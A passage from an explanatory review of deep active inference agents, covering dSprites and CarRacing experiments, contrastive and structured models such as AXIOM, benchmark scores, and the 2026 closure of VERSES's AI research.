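| $H[P]-H[Q]-\psi r$ | A prediction more certain than the belief | No |
| $-\psi r$ | Nothing | Yes, with two of three action rules |

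They combined each definition with three ways of choosing actions: always taking the action with the best score, sampling actions at random with better scores making an action more likely (softmax sampling), or usually taking the best action but sometimes a random one, with random actions becoming rarer during training (the ε-greedy rule). Only the reward-maximising agent solved the task, and it did so faster with the ε-greedy rule than when it always took the best action. Every agent failed with softmax sampling. Even the best agent collected less reward than the deep Q-network.

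The fourth stage completed the agent by adding a network for choosing actions. Most of the fifteen combinations crashed when their free energy stopped being a valid number. The only one that didn't crash maximised reward, used softmax sampling and did no better than chance. Information gain cannot explain that failure, so at least part of the problem was the design's numerical instability and the way it chose actions.

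### Why one agent kept choosing "down"

Champion and colleagues examined the agent that used the first score in the table, the estimate they consider most principled. It chose "down" almost every time. Its transition network made confident predictions about moving down and uncertain ones about the other three actions, which the agent had hardly tried.

The score explains this behaviour. Suppose the network predicts the effect of "down" exactly, so the divergence is zero, but misjudges "left" by two standard deviations in one latent dimension. If both distributions have the same variance, the divergence for "left" is 2²/2 = 2. With $\psi=1$, that penalty is as large as the gap between the best and worst rewards. The agent therefore prefers "down", collects more data about it and predicts its effect even better, while its predictions for the other actions stay poor. "Down" is also the best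 action to repeat. Shapes start on the left as often as on the right, so always moving down gives an average reward of zero. If the agent repeats any other action, the shape never reaches the bottom edge and the reward is −1.

Champion and colleagues call the divergence information gain, but a large divergence counts against an action. An image that teaches the agent a lot moves its belief far from the prediction, which should count in the action's favour if the agent is meant to be curious. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against using this estimate but weak evidence against rewarding information gain. The third score in the table is a better test of rewarding information gain because it has the same form as the state term in the 2020 paper. The ε-greedy run with that score crashed after about 270,000 iterations.

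In a further experiment, agents maximised reward alone for 200,000 iterations and then had a fraction of the divergence added to their score. Adding only 1% of the divergence cut their reward drastically, but this may still be a large penalty because the divergence has no upper limit, while the reward cannot exceed 1.

They also calculated the information term, as other researchers had defined it, for small tables of probabilities. It worked as intended when the agent's predicted belief matched the prior the model used to interpret observations. When the two differed, maximising the term could lose information. True information gain is never negative on average, but this term can fall below zero because it subtracts a penalty for the mismatch. In the 2024 journal version, Champion and colleagues conclude that the right formulation of the term for deep active inference remains an open question.

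In their experiments, the agent that acted at random learned the dynamics of dSprites better than the agent that maximised reward, probably because it saw more varied data. This supports the case for exploration and fits Fountas and colleagues' finding that the versions that explored more predicted reward better.

### Why the original agent succeeded

Champion and colleagues also state that the 2020 agent does solve dSprites, though they give no score for it. Their failures therefore do not carry over to the original design, which differs from theirs in several ways:

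| | 2020 agent | Champion and colleagues' agents |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating actions | Tree search through imagined futures | Critic trained by bootstrapping |
| Information terms | Entropies computed from imagined images | Divergence or entropies computed from the next real image |
| Reward | Part of the image, which the decoder predicts | A separate number, which trains the critic |
| Training on dSprites | About 35 million transitions | 500,000 actions |

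The sign of the information term is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The public 2020 code has a reversed sign in its state term, so its score has the same form as the fourth score Champion and colleagues tested, which failed with a critic. The tree search, the heavier weight on reward and the roughly seventyfold difference in experience could each have made up for a poor information term, but Champion and colleagues did not vary them separately.

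They could not reproduce the Animal-AI results, because the public code no longer included the part that runs that environment.

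## Later agents, standard benchmarks and the dispute over scaling

One referee of the 2020 paper asked for results on a published benchmark that others had run. *Deep Active Inference for Pixel-Based Discrete Control* (van Hoeffelen and Lanillos, 2021) tested a different deep active inference agent on CarRacing, a driving game from OpenAI Gym for which several other methods already had scores.

### Car racing from pixels

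The player sees part of a track from above and steers, accelerates and brakes. Covering every tile of the track earns 1,000 points in total and each frame subtracts 0.1, so a full lap in 700 frames scores 930. The game counts as solved when an agent averages more than 900 over 100 consecutive episodes, each on a new random track.

The agent builds on a design by van der Himst and Lanillos (2020), in *Deep Active Inference for Partially Observable MDPs*, which matched or outperformed a deep Q-network at balancing CartPole from images. It has an encoder, a decoder, a transition network, a network that chooses actions, and a network that estimates expected free energy by bootstrapping, as Millidge's agent did. It does not search through imagined futures. Van Hoeffelen and Lanillos first trained the encoder on images from 10,000 steps of human play, then froze it.

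The agent averaged 494 points, against 515 for the study's own deep Q-network. Published scores for other methods included 652 for an actor-critic agent and 906 for World Models, which also compresses images and learns to predict what follows. The active inference agent therefore scored close to a basic model-free learner but far below another agent with a learned model. One difference is that World Models predicts with a recurrent network, which carries a memory of earlier states, while the active inference agent infers motion from a short stack of recent frames. Learning was also unreliable, with only six of ten runs succeeding. Without the pretrained encoder, the agent rarely showed any grasp of the task.

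The experiment is a poor test of curiosity because, apart from reward, the agent gives higher scores to actions when the next image leaves its belief close to what it predicted. The score that kept Champion and colleagues' dSprites agent choosing "down" also favoured such actions.

### Recognising a goal without redrawing it

Mazzaglia, Verbelen and Dhoedt (2021), in *Contrastive Active Inference*, blamed a different part of the design, the decoder. A decoder uses much of its capacity on details that don't matter for the task, and comparing an imagined picture with a goal picture pixel by pixel can be misleading. For example, an agent facing a closed door may be one action from its goal even though its current view looks nothing like the goal picture.

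Their agent has no decoder. It learns a function that gives a high value to an image and a hidden state from the same moment, and a low value to mismatched pairs. To plan, it uses this function to judge how well an imagined state fits a picture of the goal, which takes the place of reward. Its objective for future actions is

$$\mathcal{G} = -I(S;\tilde{O}) - \mathbb{E}\left[H(Q(a|s))\right]$$

Here $I(S;\tilde{O})$ is the mutual information between imagined states and goal images, which the agent estimates from the learned function, and $H$ is the entropy of the agent's choice of actions. The expected information gain about hidden states, which was a separate term in the starting formula, no longer appears.

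Mazzaglia and colleagues compared four agents with similar networks and the same training routine. Two were versions of Dreamer, a model-based reinforcement learner that received rewards. One reconstructed images, and the other used contrastive learning instead of reconstruction. The other two were active inference agents, one with a decoder and one that used contrastive learning without a decoder. On Reacher, where a two-jointed arm must put its tip inside a sphere, the contrastive active inference agent was the fastest to reach stable high rewards. The version with a decoder failed in every run. It rated a pose very different from the goal at 0.98, against 1.00 for the goal, because the two pictures differed in so few pixels. In a small grid world, the contrastive active inference agent matched Dreamer. In a larger one, it reached the goal twice as consistently as the version with a decoder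 but did less well than Dreamer.

The contrastive component needed 13.8 times fewer arithmetic operations than the decoder it replaced. Training the contrastive active inference agent took 0.84 times as long as training Dreamer, while active inference with a decoder took 3.24 times as long. With moving video behind the arm, the ordinary Dreamer failed and both contrastive agents succeeded. The robustness therefore came from contrastive learning, which works equally well in a reinforcement learner. Active inference contributed the use of a goal picture instead of a hand-written reward function, an idea reinforcement learning researchers had already explored.

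### Millidge's argument that little distinctive remains

After building one of the first neural-network agents, Millidge came to think that "scaling active inference" was the wrong way to frame the problem. At its most abstract, active inference treats reward as a probability distribution and infers which actions fit it, and this idea doesn't depend on the size of the world. The early agents were limited to small worlds because their generative models used tables, so the framework scales as far as its generative model does.

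Neural networks remove that limit, but they also give the agent the same components as deep reinforcement learning. The objectives turn out to be close as well. Researchers already knew how to write reinforcement learning as inference by adding an imaginary variable that marks each step as optimal or not, with a probability proportional to the exponential of the reward. Mazzaglia and colleagues give the resulting quantity to minimise as

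$$-\mathbb{E}\left[r(s,a)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[H(Q(a|s))\right]$$

An agent that minimises this objective collects reward while keeping its actions varied. The main difference from active inference is that reinforcement learning puts the goal in the likelihood of the "optimal" marker, while active inference puts it in the prior over observations. Designers can therefore use algorithms from either field in the other.

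The remaining possible advantage is information gain. Millidge tried to derive it from first principles and concluded that expected free energy does not follow from a standard Bayesian treatment of choosing actions, and that the published derivations were wrong or largely assumed their conclusion. Information-seeking does arise if the agent tries to match a whole distribution of desired outcomes instead of maximising expected reward. But a reinforcement learning designer who wants exploration can just add a bonus for it. Millidge therefore thinks active inference offers theoretical insight but nothing special that would improve results on practical tasks.

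The experiments above fit this argument well. Mazzaglia and colleagues borrowed their networks and training routine from model-based reinforcement learning, and their agent performed much as a reinforcement learner with those parts would. But the argument covers only generative models made of general-purpose neural networks. Millidge exempts models with more built-in structure, which may allow faster learning than gradient descent, and regards scaling them as one of the most promising directions for the field.

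### Friston's hierarchy of tables

Friston, Heins and colleagues (2025) take this direction in *From pixels to planning*, first released as a preprint in 2024. They acknowledge that applications of active inference "have been largely limited to small-scale problems". They keep the tables and stack them in a hierarchy. They call the result a *renormalising generative model*, after a technique in physics that replaces a detailed description with a coarser one while keeping the properties of interest.

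A black-and-white picture of 4 by 4 pixels can take 65,536 forms. If the model cuts it into four blocks of 2 by 2 pixels, each block has at most 16 patterns. If the training pictures combine these patterns in only 100 ways, the next level needs 100 states, and four tables of 16 by 100 entries link them to the blocks. The model can repeat the step for larger pictures. It also groups states over time, so a sequence of states at one level becomes a single event at the next, and a plan made at the top covers a long stretch of action. The upper levels stay small only if the same combinations recur. If almost every picture combined its blocks in a new way, the next level would need almost as many states as there were pictures.

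Friston and colleagues apply the model to handwritten digits, short films, music and Atari-like games. It can represent a scene without a count of the objects in it, because it stores local patterns and patterns of those patterns. But, as they point out, no one can use the finished model to work out how a scene would look if the object in front moved behind another.

They decline to benchmark any of this, saying that their aim is to maximise model evidence and that "this is not a machine learning paper". In the same passage they call it self-evident that their methods are generally more sample-efficient than existing ones, but that claim needs a comparison to support it. A follow-up, *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning*, applied this type of model to a small arcade game.

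In August 2026, Zaghw, Pashea and colleagues, including Friston, wrote in *Renormalising Generative Models for Active Inference* that scaling discrete models to rich domains "remains difficult". They also found the 2024 framework hard to reproduce, because the published mathematics is compact and the Matlab software includes choices that the equations leave out. For example, if the model gives equal weight to probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 for an observation, the equations use the average of the logarithms, −1.204, while the software uses the logarithm of the average, −0.693. Zaghw and colleagues provide a verified Python version and leave testing on machine-learning benchmarks to later work.

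In *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models*, Da Costa, Ansari and colleagues (2025) argue that the main obstacle is learning a model's structure and its parameters together. Ten variables can depend on one another in more than a trillion ways. They propose fixing most of the structure in advance and searching over only four settings, such as the number of levels. But they list scaling as only partly achieved and say the approach needs tests in higher-dimensional environments.

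### AXIOM, an agent that adds parts as it learns

The strongest numerical evidence for structured models comes from Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues (2025), in *AXIOM*, a group largely from the company VERSES that included Tschantz and Friston. Their agent, AXIOM, has no neural networks. It uses *mixture models*, which explain data as coming from several clusters, each with its own probability distribution. In a bat-and-ball game, they would work as follows:

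- The *slot* model treats each pixel as a colour and a position and groups the pixels into objects, such as the ball and the bat.
- The *identity* model sorts objects into types by colour and shape, so that whatever the agent learns about one ball applies to every ball.
- The *transition* model holds a shared library of simple motions, such as falling or sliding left. Each is a linear rule that turns an object's present state into its next one.
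- The *recurrent* model predicts the reward and which motion comes next, given the object's type and position, the action and the nearest other object. It can learn, for instance, that a falling ball close to the bat will bounce.

All four models start small and grow. When new data $y$ arrive, the agent finds the existing cluster $c$ that explains them best and keeps them there if

$$\ell_c \geq \ln p_0(y) + \ln \alpha$$

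where $\ell_c$ is the expected log-probability of the data under that cluster, $p_0(y)$ is their probability under an empty cluster, and $\alpha$ sets how readily the model grows. If the test fails, the agent creates a new cluster, up to a fixed maximum. This lets it learn from a single event. Every 500 frames it also tries merging clusters in the recurrent model, and keeps a merger if this lowers an expected free energy for predicting reward and motion. Having lost points when the ball hit the floor in several places, it can conclude that the whole floor is bad.

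AXIOM plans by simulating between 64 and 512 futures and choosing the sequence of actions with the lowest expected free energy, which combines predicted reward with information gain about the recurrent model. The printed formula has a sign that would penalise information gain, but this is probably a misprint, because the text describes an agent that seeks information.

### AXIOM's scores on Gameworld 10k

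Heins and colleagues designed a benchmark of ten simple games, Gameworld 10k, and gave each agent 10,000 steps per game. They compared AXIOM with BBF, a highly sample-efficient model-free agent, and DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer. The table gives the mean total reward over ten runs.

| Game | AXIOM | AXIOM without information gain | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −71 | −90 | −114 |
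| Bounce | 27 | 8 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −7 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −32 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 190 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 200 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | 207 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 216 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 181 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −43 | −96 | −55 |

AXIOM beat both rivals in six games, by very wide margins in Gold and Hunt, and tied with the better rival in Aviate and Jump. In Cross and Drive its mean was below both rivals', although Heins and colleagues describe its performance as higher or on par in every game.

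Removing information gain raised AXIOM's mean score in eight of the ten games. Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but without the term AXIOM beat both rivals in nine games instead of six. Heins and colleagues explain that curiosity draws the agent towards states that are informative but lose points. The score is also a total over the first 10,000 steps, so it counts every point lost while exploring but would miss any later benefit. AXIOM's advantage over deep reinforcement learning on this benchmark therefore does not depend on information gain. Tschantz and colleagues' early sample-efficiency result also came from an agent with its information terms switched off.

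Merging clusters mattered much more in some games. Without it, AXIOM's score fell from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt. These drops support the case for structured models.

AXIOM is also small, with between 0.3 and 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. Updating its model takes 18 milliseconds per step on an Nvidia A100 graphics card, but planning brings the total to between 270 and 552 milliseconds. That is faster than DreamerV3, which takes about 1,044 milliseconds, and slower than BBF, which does not plan and takes 135.

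The benchmark suits AXIOM because its games consist of single-coloured shapes that move smoothly and occasionally collide, which is roughly the kind of world AXIOM assumes from the start. The rival agents have to learn from scratch that there are objects. Heins and colleagues deliberately chose simple pictures to test how agents learn dynamics instead of how they separate objects from a background, and they confirmed that the rivals improve with more than 10,000 steps. They acknowledge that they engineered AXIOM's assumptions by hand and have not tested it on the complicated control tasks common in reinforcement learning. They hope that agents able to discover such assumptions could move on to Atari or Minecraft. The scores are good evidence that the right assumptions make learning much faster, but they don't show how well AXIOM would perform where those assumptions are wrong.

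### Experiments in 2026

Rangarajan and Rao (2026) address long plans in *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations*. Their agent learns a *successor representation*, a table of how often it can expect to visit each state from any given starting state, with later visits counting for less. It groups states with similar entries into regions, typically rooms, and learns a route from each region to its neighbours, so it can plan from region to region instead of step by step. Because the table does not depend on reward, the agent can also replan immediately when the goal moves.

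On the mountain car, the agent needed 8 planning decisions, compared with 105 for the same method without regions. In the largest of three simulated mazes, it reached all six goals, while the version without regions reached none. These problems are still small, since the experimenters divided the mountain car's positions and speeds into 100 states and the largest maze had about 736. In most of the tasks the agent sees the true state, so it gains nothing by seeking information, and expected free energy reduces to expected reward. The results support planning in a hierarchy, which reinforcement learning researchers have studied for decades. The only reinforcement learner in the comparison was simple Q-learning.

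In *Active Inference as the Test-Time Scaling Law for Physical AI Agents*, Hashash, Thomas and colleagues (2026), again including Friston, make a broader claim. Their agent normally acts from a habit learned by Q-learning. When an observation surprises it beyond a set threshold, it starts planning with expected free energy, and the solutions it finds gradually become new habits. They tested it on a simulated car approaching a crossing, where a pedestrian stepped out on green after training in which pedestrians appeared only at red lights. The agent completed every test episode, compared with 3% for Q-learning and 5% for a Bayesian reinforcement learner, and it planned about 63% as often as the Bayesian learner.

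This supports the idea of saving deliberation for surprising moments, but it is not a scaling law in the usual sense, which would relate performance to computing power or experience over a wide range. The simulation has 64 states, three actions and one unforeseen event. Even that event was not very improbable, since the agent's world model initially gave a pedestrian on green a probability of about 0.25.

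*JAXbounce* (Kaul, Klar and colleagues, 2026) addresses the lack of a shared benchmark for active inference with continuous states and actions. In the game, an agent with noisy observations moves a bat to catch a falling ball. The agent knows the rules of motion in advance, and the version that works from images uses a pretrained encoder. Kaul and colleagues left the information term out of the main runs because the agent had little to discover. In a separate demonstration with unknown friction, the agent with this term moved its friction estimate from 0.25 towards the true value of 0.35.

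The image-based agent did worse as its images got larger. In the hardest scenario, with no added noise, it caught 83% of balls from images of 16 by 16 pixels, 67% at 32 by 32 and 33% at 64 by 64. Kaul and colleagues blame the encoder's poor handling of noise, but the decline on clean images suggests that the small encoder also handled larger images poorly. Planning also took a lot of computation. At each of 150 steps, the agent simulated 300 plans of 100 steps each, or 4.5 million predictions per trial. The benchmark does not yet compare active inference with reinforcement learning, because the only alternative to active inference was a hand-written rule that calculates where the ball will land.

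### VERSES ends its AI research

On 18 June 2026, VERSES (2026) announced that it would stop all AI research and development. Friston resigned as its chief science officer. The company cited its limited capital, conditions in the capital markets, the state of its product development and the time it would take to earn revenue. Its interim chief executive said that four months of attempts to raise money, merge or sell assets had failed. VERSES had already been short of money in 2025, when it cut staff and arranged financing with a nominal value of 14 million Canadian dollars, of which the first instalment was 700,000.

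The decision is not evidence about whether active inference scales. A company can run out of money even if its method is sound, and VERSES reported no experiment in which its agents had failed on a larger problem. Technical difficulties may partly explain the state of its products, but the announcement gives no way to separate them from the lack of funds. The group behind AXIOM has lost its main corporate base for trying the agent on harder games.
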